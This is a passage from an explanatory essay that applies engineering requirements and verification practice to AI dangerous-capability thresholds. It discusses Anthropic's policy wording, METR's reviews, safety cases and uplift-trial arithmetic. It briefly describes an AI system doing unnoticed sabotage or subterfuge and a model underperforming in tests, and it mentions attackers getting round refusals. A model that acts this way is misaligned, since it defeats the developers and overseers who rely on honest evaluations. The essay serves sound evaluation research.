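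Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern", and the rewrite altered the threshold's meaning as well as its clarity. The threshold now covers more weapons, because the harm no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. But it covers fewer kinds of assistance, because the model now has to replace a specialist, where before it only had to help significantly. A model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing its missing expert might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. In engineering terms, Anthropic was both validating the sentence (checking whether it described the right danger) and verifying it (checking whether it was well formed) in the same edit.

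Several phrases remain untestable:

- The footnotes on the team, the year and the number of specialists all give examples instead of limits. A team with half a million dollars could fall on either side.
- The stages of the task apply "as relevant", which is an escape clause.
- The team "could" accomplish the task, but there is no success rate or deadline. One team in two within a year would be a very different danger from one team in fifty within a decade.
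- "Currently" moves with the calendar. If some other barrier overtakes scarce expertise, the first sentence of the threshold may no longer describe anything.
- COVID-19 killed people, closed schools and shrank economies. Anthropic does not specify which of these consequences counts.

NASA's "To Be Resolved" label would suit those footnotes. "Hundreds" could become "300, to be resolved", with a name and a date beside it.

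Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that might pursue aims their developers did not intend, is even vaguer. It covers systems that people "highly" rely on and that have "extensive" access to sensitive assets and "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system meets the threshold if it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "substantially" more likely. Only the sabotage has something like a definition. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the table that irreversible sabotage would generally mean sabotage that goes unnoticed, and this makes it harder to test for.

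### The version 3.1 rewrite of "double the rate of progress"

Vague wording matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took judgments "more subjective than we would like". Ambiguity had earlier contributed to two of the four lapses that Anthropic described after its 2024 compliance review.

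Version 3.0 appeared two weeks later with a new test. A model would cross the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found two meanings in this, even though it included a number and a reference period. It could mean that AI capabilities as a whole would advance twice as fast, or that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified that the rate of progress in overall capabilities must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI.

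The two meanings differ widely in Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. Doubling the ninefold gain instead would give an 18-fold gain, which is only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

Suppose researchers become twice as productive and, optimistically, this brings two years of efficiency gains in one. Efficiency, which normally triples in a year, improves 3 × 3 = 9-fold, but computing power still only triples, so the total improvement is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. The company would have crossed the threshold under one reading of version 3.0 and be well short of it under the other.

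Version 3.1 also added the alternative test of whether models could "fully substitute" for Anthropic's "entire set" of research scientists and engineers. "Fully" and "entire" are absolutes, which INCOSE warns against. Read literally, they mean the test would not be met if models could do everything except one small part of one engineer's job.

The other change made the statement harder to test. Version 3.0 had compared progress with a historical period that anyone could look up, while version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect in a world without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, and that AI tools kept it at the usual ninefold. Progress would then be exactly double the expected rate without having visibly sped up, because ninefold progress in one year equals two years of threefold progress (3 ×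 3).

Anthropic noticed this problem too, and in July it revised the threshold again. Under version 3.4, progress must also be double the fastest rate the company has observed without significant AI contributions, over at least three generations of models. In the slowdown example, if ninefold was the fastest such rate, the company would now need 81-fold progress to cross the threshold. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

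### The new wording in use

A case close to the threshold in the revised text soon arose. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the risk report. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold.

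INCOSE's rule on ranges applies here. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%, and the threshold has no margin to tell an assessor how to treat a near miss. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed it. Cotra (2026), however, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from the published findings and the policy text that Anthropic had already crossed it by November. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

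No wording would have removed all of this disagreement. A more precise statement can get two assessors to look for the same quantity, but that quantity may still be hard to measure. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, yet its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations".

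The threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubled rate, and that phrase did change the outcome. On 10 November the company declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

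Expectations are worth including because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for observations will act late. But a forecast is much harder for an outsider to check than an observation, especially if the forecast is unpublished. Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic could keep the early warning and make it easier to check by splitting the sentence into two thresholds. One would cover the observed rate, with a margin for error. The other would cover the expected rate and require the company to record the forecast, its date and the models it concerns, so that a reviewer could later compare it with what happened.

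## Splitting the harm into steps and tracing each step to a test

A tester could now use the running example's statement of harm, but testing it directly would mean supervising dozens of people for four weeks whenever a new model came out. Shorter tests of the separate steps an attacker has to take would be much cheaper. Engineers have a similar problem with large requirements. Nobody can fully check "the spacecraft shall land safely" before the landing, for example, so engineers split such a requirement into smaller ones and record how they connect.

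### Parents, children and the links between them

A derived requirement is one that engineers deduce from a higher-level requirement once they have settled on a design. ISO/IEC/IEEE call the higher-level requirement the parent and the derived one the child. The kettle has to switch off its heating element within ten seconds of boiling. If the designer decides to use a thermostat that reacts to steam, she might write two children:

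- K2.1: The thermostat shall react within six seconds after steam reaches it.
- K2.2: The switch shall cut the current within two seconds after the thermostat reacts.

Traceability is the recorded link between these sentences. An engineer can follow it up from K2.2 to find out why the switch has to be so quick, or down from the parent to find every part that contributes to switching off and every test that covers it. Engineers keep the links in a table called a traceability matrix, and NASA wants each requirement to have its own number so that other documents can refer to it.

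NASA's checklist has two questions for any split. The first is whether each child requirement is necessary to meet its parent. A bell that rings at boiling point would trace up to no requirement, and NASA suggests asking what is the worst that could happen without it. The second question, which is much harder to answer, is whether the children are "together sufficient". K2.1 and K2.2 add up to eight seconds, within the ten allowed, but they don't cover the case where someone leaves the lid open and the steam escapes before reaching the thermostat. The kettle then keeps boiling while meeting both requirements. To find the missing requirement about the lid, somebody has to imagine the parent failing while every child passes.

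### Mars Polar Lander

A gap of this kind probably caused the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which stopped communicating on 3 December 1999. Its descent engines had most likely shut down 40 metres above the ground, as in the case from the INCOSE teaching material. The fullest account is *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board appointed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

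Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The engineers wrote system requirements for using these sensors, and from them derived requirements for the software:

| System requirement, in brief | In the software requirements? |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Yes |
| Do not use the readings until the lander is 12 metres (later 40 metres) above the surface | No |
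| Check each sensor before using it, and ignore any that seems to have failed | Yes |
| Treat two touchdown readings in a row from one sensor as a landing | Yes |

The omission mattered because the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal a landing for a few hundredths of a second. The software read the sensor every hundredth of a second, so a false signal that lasted two hundredths always produced two touchdown readings in a row. The software stored "touchdown" and never erased it. At 40 metres it checked the sensor, which was no longer signalling, and classed it as healthy. At that height, a stored touchdown and a healthy sensor were enough to make the software shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers on the next lander fixed the fault with one line of code that erased the stored value.

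A traceability matrix might not have exposed the gap. Every software requirement traced up to a system requirement, so an upward check would have found nothing wrong. A downward check could also have missed the gap, because the altitude rule was one sentence in a numbered requirement that also covered how often to read the sensors, and that requirement had lower-level requirements traced to it. Under INCOSE's rule that a requirement should state only one thing, the altitude rule would have had its own number and probably an obviously empty row in the matrix.

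The altitude rule also did not state its purpose, which, according to JPL, was to protect against failed sensors and false signals. The software designers therefore did not know to guard against a brief false signal, and the testers did not know to simulate one. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor any of the test plans called for checking immunity to such signals.

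The project came close to finding the fault. In June 1997 a test of the legs showed the false signals, but two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 the team ran the right test, unfolding the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. Technicians rewired them and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but nobody repeated the unfolding test. Shortly before the landing, a team of experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but JPL reports that the contractor's description of the software left them with no concerns.

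The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not confirm the cause, although it had "little doubt" about what it was. In each of two later tests with the next lander's legs at Martian temperatures, at least one sensor gave a false signal that lasted long enough to shut down the engines.

### The Common Criteria and the written rationale

A matrix records that someone linked two requirements, but it does not show that meeting the lower one would achieve the higher one. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, require a written argument as well.

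The writer of a security specification starts with a list of threats. For each threat, the writer states at least one security objective, which says in plain language what the product or its surroundings will do about it. The writer then uses templates from a catalogue to turn the product's objectives into detailed requirements. In one of the standard's examples, the product has to provide a trusted communication channel, and the writer chooses among four named protocols.

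At both stages the author has to show that every objective traces up to something and that every threat has an objective tracing to it. The author also gives a rationale explaining why the objectives linked to a threat would together counter it if all were achieved. Countering a threat can mean making it less likely or less damaging. In the standard's own example, the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B, the objective is to keep everything sent between A and B confidential, and the rationale is that the objective directly counters the threat.

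Two other rules in the standard would have been useful on the lander. A catalogue entry can list other requirements it depends on, and an author who leaves one of them out has to justify the omission in writing. Reading the sensors early was safe only if the software ignored the early readings, so listing the second requirement as a dependency of the first would have forced somebody to notice that it was missing. The standard also lets authors make assumptions about a product's surroundings, which evaluators treat as true without testing, but never about the product's own behaviour. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer from assuming that a model had done its best in a test.

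Even a perfect rationale covers only the security problem "as defined", so it cannot reveal a threat that the author left out.

### A safety case template for cyberattacks

The closest AI equivalent is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear, railway and aviation engineers already write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) drafts one covering cyberattack risk. It is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that a model, even without safeguards, cannot raise the risk unacceptably.

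| Level | Example from the template | What the developer must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | The list of attack types is complete |
| Threat model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The developer chose the right threat models |
| Proxy tasks | The model scores below a set level on two groups of security puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them | The puzzles and the score levels are adequate |
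| Evaluation | An automated run with human oversight gives a low score | The test conditions were suitable and brought out the model's full ability |

Each entry in the last column resembles NASA's question about whether the parts together are enough. Goemans and colleagues suggest evidence for most of them, such as expert review or experiments with real people, but they assume three without evidence. The assumption that conventional and novel attacks together cover every attack is harmless, because "novel" here means "not conventional". The other two are that they have listed everything that matters about the puzzles and that they know every main way a tester could underestimate a model. By the standard of the Common Criteria, each of these two would need a written reason. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for such safety cases.

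The branch of the argument that covers novel attacks has no test supporting it. The template relies instead on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. A traceability matrix can reasonably include these measures, as long as they aren't mistaken for tests. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread faster than the monitoring can detect it, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

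The template also saves work by testing at least the "easiest" threat models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This seems too optimistic, because a model that is useless to a novice can still give a skilled group the last step it needs on CSIS's ladder.

Later work has looked at how much confidence such an argument deserves. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as true or false but suggested attaching probabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, an established method for building safety cases and judging confidence in them, to the same template. It separates whether the argument is valid and sound from how to handle any remaining doubts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British training centre for safe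 AI, draws on safety assurance in other industries to propose rebuilding the foundations of AI safety cases, and includes a worked case on deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction.

Goemans and colleagues also list reasons their argument might fail. For example, "interaction effects" between tasks could make the separate scores a poor guide to what a model can do overall.

### The running example in four steps

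The invented scenario had two stages, getting into the network and halting it. Splitting each stage in two gives four steps. If we assume for now that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing all four is the four success rates multiplied together.

| Step | With only a search engine | One large gain | Three modest gains |
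|---|---|---|---|
| H1.1 Find a weak point | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| H1.2 Get into the network | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| H1.3 Gain control of the machines that matter | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| H1.4 Keep the network down for a working day | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| **All four** | **0.10** | **0.18** | **about 0.30** |

In the middle case the model is a superb assistant at one step, raising success from 50% to 90%, yet the whole attack succeeds only 18% of the time. That is well short of the 30% danger line. Even perfect help with that step would bring the total only to 20%. In the last column no step improves by more than 22 percentage points, but the gains multiply, and the total reaches the line. (To be exact, it comes to 29.9%, and raising the three steps to 73% would give 31%.)

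Suppose a tester sets an alarm on each step that goes off at a gain of 30 points. It goes off for the model with one large gain, which is below the danger line, but not for the model with three modest gains, which is almost at it. Lowering the alarm to 20 points would catch both models, but it would also flag a model that gained 20 points on a single step and brought the total to only 14%.

The kettle's designer avoids this problem by deciding how to divide the ten seconds. She can allot six to the thermostat and two to the switch, and hold each supplier to its limit. A tester can't control how a model's abilities are spread across the steps. Many different combinations of gains reach 30%, so no single set of limits on the separate steps can replace the overall limit. The matrix needs a row for the combined result, with its own rule for calculating it.

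By the same arithmetic, a low score on one step rules out concern about a model only if people rarely manage that step without it. Goemans and colleagues count their two groups of puzzles as adequate if a low score on either shows that the threat model is of no concern. In the running example, suppose a model raises the success rate on two of the steps to 90% but doesn't help with H1.4. People manage H1.4 half the time without the model, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32%.

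Because the success rates multiply, halving the rate of any one step halves the total, so the firm can choose whichever step is cheapest to defend. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly describes using step-by-step models to find bottlenecks in an attack and decide where to put protective effort. Bottlenecks also suggest where help from an AI model could do the most damage. Perfect help with H1.1, which most people manage anyway, would raise the total only from 10% to 12.5%.

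All of this depends on the four steps being the right ones, so the split needs a rationale too. H1.2 may not be necessary, for example, because someone could flood the firm's internet connection from outside without getting into the network. Flooding would stop messages but probably leave files on the firm's own server within reach, so it would not meet the glossary's definition of "halt", a state in which no employee can open a shared file or send a message. If the firm kept its files online, flooding might meet that definition, and the four steps would miss it. There may also be several ways to complete one step. If a participant can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting faulty software, and each works 30% of the time independently, at least one works 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of the time. A tester who tried only one route would record 30% and underestimate the whole attack's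 chance of success.

### When the steps are not independent

Differences in ability between people can be enough to make the calculation wrong. Suppose half the participants are quick learners who succeed at each of the last three steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed only 10% of the time. The average success rate for each of those steps is still 50%, so multiplying the averages still gives 10%. But the quick learners complete the whole attack 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and the others almost never do, so the true average is 29%. The search-engine group would be almost at the danger line without help from the model.

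The error can also exaggerate uplift. Suppose the model does nothing for the quick learners but raises the others' success rate from 10% to 50% at each of the last three steps. The average success rate at each of those steps rises to 70%, and multiplying the averages gives an apparent rise in the overall success rate from 10% to 27%. The actual rise is from 29% to 34%, because most of the people who could complete the attack with the model could already do so without it.

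Dependence can also work against the attacker. A clumsy entry might alert the firm's administrator and make every later step harder. The four weeks and the 1,000 dollars must cover the whole attack, so a tester who gave participants a fresh four weeks for each step would overestimate their chance of success. The four average rates (80%, 50%, 50% and 50%) are consistent with a true success rate for the whole attack anywhere from zero to 50%.

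A tester can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only among the people who completed the ones before it. Multiplying these rates always gives the correct overall rate. For the mixed group of learners, the rates are 80%, 50%, 82% and 89%, and their product is the correct 29%. The disadvantage is that few people reach the end, since only about 33 out of 100 participants would attempt the last step.

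In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks using the six-step method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They split each attack into steps from a standard catalogue and used benchmark scores to estimate how AI would affect the attack. They then combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk.

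Murray and colleagues estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success, and all four contributed to the increase. The running example measures only the chance of success. If a model doubled the number of attackers and left their success rate at 10%, twice as many firms would lose a working day, but the danger line would not reflect the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, because AI risk modelling is new and their method has limitations.

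*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the rates for successive steps. The formula is correct because each rate is defined as the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. But the rates it estimates do not vary with the attacker's skill, and the paper acknowledges that it neglects correlation between stages. These simplifications give wrong results for the quick and slow learners.

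Their paper also includes a rare comparison of the two approaches. For one type of attack, multiplying the step rates gives a success rate of 0.084. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a whole simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs, about seven times the predicted rate. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since an earlier evaluation of the same model also exceeded the prediction, with three successes in ten. Dependence between steps may not be the main cause either, because the step rates came from estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, while the simulation tested the takeover of a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues do not explain the gap.

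Testers could find out more fairly easily by running the step tests and the whole attack with the same model on the same simulated network. If the product of the step results regularly matched the full result, they could use the quicker step tests for most new models and keep the four-week study for the few that came close to the threshold.

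## Choosing verification methods and filling in the matrix

Deciding which models get the quick step tests and which get the four-week study means weighing the effort each check takes against what it can prove. Engineers face this choice with every requirement, and the best time to make it is while they are still writing the requirement.

### The four classical methods

NASA recognises four ways of verifying a requirement, which the kettle can illustrate.

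| Method | What the engineer does | Kettle example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Looks at the product, its drawings or its records | Looks for the maximum fill line | A visible feature is there |
| Analysis | Calculates from a model or from data on the parts | Works out the boiling time from the element's power | The design should work, if the model is right |
| Demonstration | Uses the product and watches, without collecting detailed data | Asks someone to open the lid with one hand | The product can do it at least once |
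| Test | Uses the product under controlled conditions and records detailed data | Times a litre from 15 °C to boiling | How the product performs at the points tested |

Testing takes the most resources. Analysis is often much cheaper, and engineers can do it before the product exists. For example, a 2,000-watt element would bring a litre of water from 15 °C to boiling in about 178 seconds if no heat escaped, well within the four minutes allowed. But heat does escape and limescale builds up, so the designer will still want to time a real kettle. NASA describes this as a trade-off between a test and a "less costly but less revealing analysis".

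Analysis includes a shortcut called similarity. *Implementing a Structured Verification Framework to Improve Verification Requirements Quality*, a Boeing presentation (Haskins, 2016), defines it as a review of earlier records to show that a component is similar or identical, in design and manufacturing process, to one that has already met equivalent or stricter requirements. For example, a manufacturer who changes only the colour of the kettle's handle can reuse the results of the old boiling test.

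### The Frontier Model Forum's three assessments

AI testers get their evidence mainly from automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials such as the four-week study. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that a computer can often run and score. In red-teaming, specialists simulate attacks or try to misuse the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, describes three kinds of argument that developers build from this evidence. The Forum calls its account a snapshot of a fast-moving field. It compares costs and durations without giving numbers.

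| Assessment | Usual evidence | Cost and time | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability: compares the new model with one already judged acceptable | Benchmarks | Lowest, and relatively quick | The new model is no more dangerous than the old one |
| Bottleneck: looks for an ability that experts think attackers now lack | Benchmarks, red-teaming, sometimes trials | Higher, because experts have to design the tasks | At least one obstacle to the harm remains |
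| Threat simulation: runs a large part of the attack in a safe setting | Uplift trials, or runs in which the model acts alone | Highest, described as "extremely resource intensive" | How much the model adds to the attack |

A relative capability assessment is an argument from similarity, but a weaker one than Boeing's. Haskins compares how two components were designed and made, while the Forum's members compare how two models score, and models with equal scores can work quite differently. The Forum acknowledges this problem and advises that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on benchmarks than an older model.

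The choice of reference model matters too. If both models seem far from the threshold, developers may accept a new model that scores modestly higher than the last one without studying it more closely. This allows risk to creep up over many releases unless developers compare every model with the same reference model. The Forum's own remedy is to set in advance how much performance can rise, or how much time can pass, before a fuller assessment is due.

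Red-teaming resembles a demonstration, and a successful attempt proves much more than a failed one. Even a success may not apply to the running example, because a professional red-teamer knows what to ask for and can recognise a wrong answer. A person with no security training might get nothing useful from the same model.

For bottlenecks, the Forum suggests human expert performance as a natural threshold. If novices with the model still perform well below experts on the key tasks, a developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. In the running example, it could become unacceptable sooner, since novices could reach the 30% danger line while still performing far worse than a professional. Bottleneck assessments also tend to cover one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas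 and another for the details.

Threat simulation is the method closest to what NASA calls end-to-end testing, in which engineers run the whole system through a realistic sequence of events. The four-week study in the running example is a threat simulation, and it would be too expensive to repeat for every model. Suppose each group has 50 people, each participant is paid 1,000 dollars a week, and the attack budgets total 100,000 dollars. The study would take 400 person-weeks, so pay would come to 400,000 dollars and the total to 500,000, not including the cost of building the simulated firm and supervising the participants.

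The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to measure the risk from the models then available, and applying the results to similar models. This saves a lot of money, but the conclusion about any other model again rests on its similarity to the models studied.

Developers can also use the three assessments in order, from least to most resource-intensive. They start with a relative comparison, look for bottlenecks if the comparison is inconclusive, and simulate the threat if they can no longer identify any bottleneck. The Forum notes that in practice developers often run several assessments at once.

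Inspection has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody can yet tell from a model's internal numbers whether the model could help someone halt a network. But testers can inspect the conditions of a test and a company's records.

### Naming a method is not enough

It is easy to write "test" beside every requirement and consider the planning finished. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2010), in *A Day in the Life of a Verification Requirement*, a presentation to INCOSE's annual symposium, warned against exactly that. Projects often took a table of methods as the only evidence that their requirements were verifiable, then left the rest to the testers. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek, who worked for the aerospace company Northrop Grumman, called naming a method "necessary, but not sufficient". They wanted the specification to answer five questions about each check:

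- What is its purpose?
- Which method will the engineers use?
- In what environment will they use it?
- Are there any special conditions, such as an unusual configuration of the product?
- What result do they expect?

One example is a requirement that a product can communicate with the people sent to recover it. Writing only "test" would leave open what to test and where. A fuller entry calls for a test on integrated hardware and software to show that the product can send and receive audio at the frequencies and ranges of standard recovery radios, and a demonstration with production equipment in a representative setting. This entry is still incomplete because both success criteria refer to details marked "TBD" (to be determined).

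Their slides also show how easily a matrix can look complete when it isn't. They list four requirements, PR-1 to PR-4, but the sample matrix assigns checks to PR-1, PR-2, PR-4 and PR-5. PR-3 has no row, and PR-5 isn't one of the listed requirements.

The result of an AI test can depend on the test environment. Suppose the plan for the running example specifies only an "uplift trial". A tester might use the public version of the model, which refuses to discuss attacks, and find no uplift. An attacker who knew how to get round the refusals might find the same model very helpful. The Forum therefore advises developers to keep versions with fewer safety restrictions for assessment, and to give the model tools and instructions that a realistic attacker would have. The plan has to specify the version, tools and instructions, or two teams could run the same "uplift trial" and reach opposite conclusions.

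Haskins offers a template for the success criterion. The engineer writes "Verification shall be considered successful when the test shows that", then repeats the requirement without its "shall" and adds measurable figures. The template makes a missing figure easy to notice but does not help the engineer choose the correct value.

Scukanec and van Gaasbeek also wanted the engineers who wrote the requirements to help plan the checks, because those engineers know what each requirement is for. Their help might have saved Mars Polar Lander, whose altitude requirement did not state its purpose.

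### Six companies' experience

Scukanec and van Gaasbeek based their advice on "lessons learned" from aerospace projects and gave no data. *Challenges and Practices in Aligning Requirements with Verification and Validation* (Bjarnason, Runeson and colleagues, 2013) provides something closer to evidence. It reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with 30 people at six companies, including developers, testers, managers and people who wrote requirements. The companies had between 50 and 1,000 software developers, and their products included systems for cars, railways and telecommunications.

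People at all six companies considered it important, and difficult, to keep requirements and testing aligned. The quality of the requirements was critical to all later work, and cooperation and communication were central. If someone changes a requirement without telling the testers, for example, the testers may keep checking the old version. One interviewee described a product that had no bug but made it hard for the customer to do what he had intended.

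Size made a difference. Under the largest company's previous process, a typical project had 14,000 requirements and more than 200,000 test cases, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Outside pressure, such as a customer or regulator insisting on traceability, also mattered. Feldt (2014), one of the researchers, listed among the study's main points that incentives to invest in this work vary between industries.

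The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but it can't show how much a product improves when authors and testers work together. Half of the interviewees came from one company. The interviewers asked different follow-up questions, so Bjarnason and colleagues did not rank the problems by frequency or the remedies by effectiveness. The interviews also took place in 2009 and 2010, at companies whose products were very different from language models.

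Even so, the problem probably carries over to AI. An outside security expert may know how an attack works, while a software engineer at the AI company builds the test. If the expert leaves once the threshold is written, the engineer has nobody to ask whether flooding the firm's internet connection from outside counts as halting its network. In an earlier study that Bjarnason and colleagues describe, companies that linked requirements to tests admitted that they rarely kept the links up to date. Interviewees in that study thought linking people was as important as linking documents.

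### The columns of a NASA matrix

The verification matrix brings these details together, with one row for each requirement. NASA allows only "shall" statements in it, each with its number and a reference to the document it came from. The fullest list of columns is in Alexander (2011), in *Requirement Assurance*, which adapts the process that NASA used for Ares I-X, a test rocket launched in October 2009. Here are the main columns, filled in for the kettle:

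| Column | Kettle entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement number | K2 |
| Requirement text | When the water boils, the kettle shall switch off its heating element within ten seconds |
| Source and links | The household's fear that the kettle will boil dry; children K2.1 and K2.2 |
| Method | Test |
| Scope of the check | Boil one litre and time the switch |
| Equipment and conditions | Electronic timer, lid closed |
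| Success criterion | The element is off within ten seconds in all 20 runs |
| Dates of the check and of the final evidence | 3 March and 10 March |
| Requirement owner | The engineer responsible for the switch |
| Rationale | Nobody can calculate reliably how steam moves under the lid |

The rationale is easy to leave out, but it lets a later reader question the choice of method. The entry for conditions also shows that the test covers only a closed lid, although the requirement applies with the lid open too.

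After the check, the owner summarizes the result and attaches the evidence, such as a signed test report. Alexander does not accept unsigned procedures or drawings. If the product does not meet the requirement, the row stays open until the engineers fix the problem or someone formally approves an exception.

The entries can still be vague. One Ares I-X sheet concerned the stiffness of a joint between two parts of the rocket. Two teams calculated the stiffness separately. It had to exceed a stated figure, and the teams' results had to "compare well". The sheet does not specify how close the results had to be, so a reviewer would have to decide that after seeing them.

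### A matrix for the running example

The running example's statement of harm is a condition, so under NASA's rule it cannot have a row of its own and needs an obligation to go with it. In the invented matrix below, R1 is that obligation and H1 is the statement of harm. The other rows are for checking H1. NASA would probably put them in the test plan, but keeping them in one table makes the gaps easier to see.

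| Row and source | Statement | Method | Environment | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, from company policy | When H1 is true of a model, the developer shall withhold the model until a named official approves its safeguards | Inspection | Release and approval records | No release comes before the approval |
| H1, from the firm owner's fear | At least 30% of participants with the model halt the simulated network, compared with 10% of those with only a search engine | Test | Simulated firm, four weeks, version of the model with few refusals | The success rate in each group |
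| H1-C, from H1 | The rates for the four steps, multiplied together, reach at least 30% | Analysis | Results from the shorter tests | The product, counting at each step only people who completed the earlier ones |
| E1, from H1 | A skilled attacker can halt the simulated network | Demonstration | The same simulated firm | One professional halts it within four weeks |
| A1, an assumption behind H1 | The simulated firm is as hard to halt as a real one | ? | ? | ? |

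E1 is worth the few resources it takes. If no participant in either group halts the network, the model may be useless, or a setup mistake may have made the simulated network impossible to halt. One success by a professional would rule out the second explanation. The numbers in H1 are still provisional, because choosing them is partly a statistical problem.

Nobody can complete row A1. A tester cannot attack real firms to find out how hard they are to halt. Records of past attacks would help only a little, because firms may never notice the attempts that failed. The tester could instead inspect some real firms and copy their equipment, but it is unclear which firms to choose. A dental practice that keeps all its files online and a machine shop with its own server might both have 50 employees, yet a novice would have to attack them in different ways.

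The gap shows what was lost in making the statement of harm testable. The owner feared for her own firm, but H1 is about a simulated one, and only an assumption that the two are alike links them. H1 does not specify which real firms the simulation represents. It could be improved by choosing a type, such as firms that keep their files on their own server, and having security specialists check the simulation against several of them. That would fill in the method and part of the environment for A1, but it would not show that the simulated and real firms are equally hard to halt.

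Deleting A1 would make the matrix look better, but it would also make the study more misleading. It would be more useful to follow ECSS (2009), a European standard for space projects, which introduced a risk assessment and a plan for reducing the risk wherever engineers verify a requirement by a method other than testing. For A1, the risk might be that real firms are much easier to halt than the simulated one, and the plan might be to act at 20% instead of 30% until there is better evidence.

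### Who signs off

INCOSE defines "verifiable" in terms of the approving authority's satisfaction, so someone has to fill that role. On Ares I-X, several people shared it. The requirement's owner approved the evidence, a systems engineer reviewed it, and a higher authority approved the collected results. One sheet, for a requirement that the rocket consist of five named parts, has separate signature lines for the owner, the systems engineer, technical management, safety staff and a lead engineer. It also lists about 50 waivers, mostly for details of how the parts fitted together, so the reader can see what the signatories accepted as well as what passed.

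NASA distinguishes verification from certification. The developer of a product often verifies it, with the customer taking part. For certification, a separate authority audits the evidence and decides whether the design is fit to fly.

AI companies mostly keep both jobs in-house, as Anthropic does with its risk reports. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. Outside reviewers such as METR can disagree in public, but the companies don't need their sign-off.

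Neither California's frontier AI act, as passed in 2025, nor the EU's AI Act requires an official to approve the results of a dangerous capability evaluation before a model is released, as a certifying authority would. California's act requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations. The EU's act gives the European Commission power to evaluate a general-purpose model and, if necessary, to have it restricted or withdrawn.

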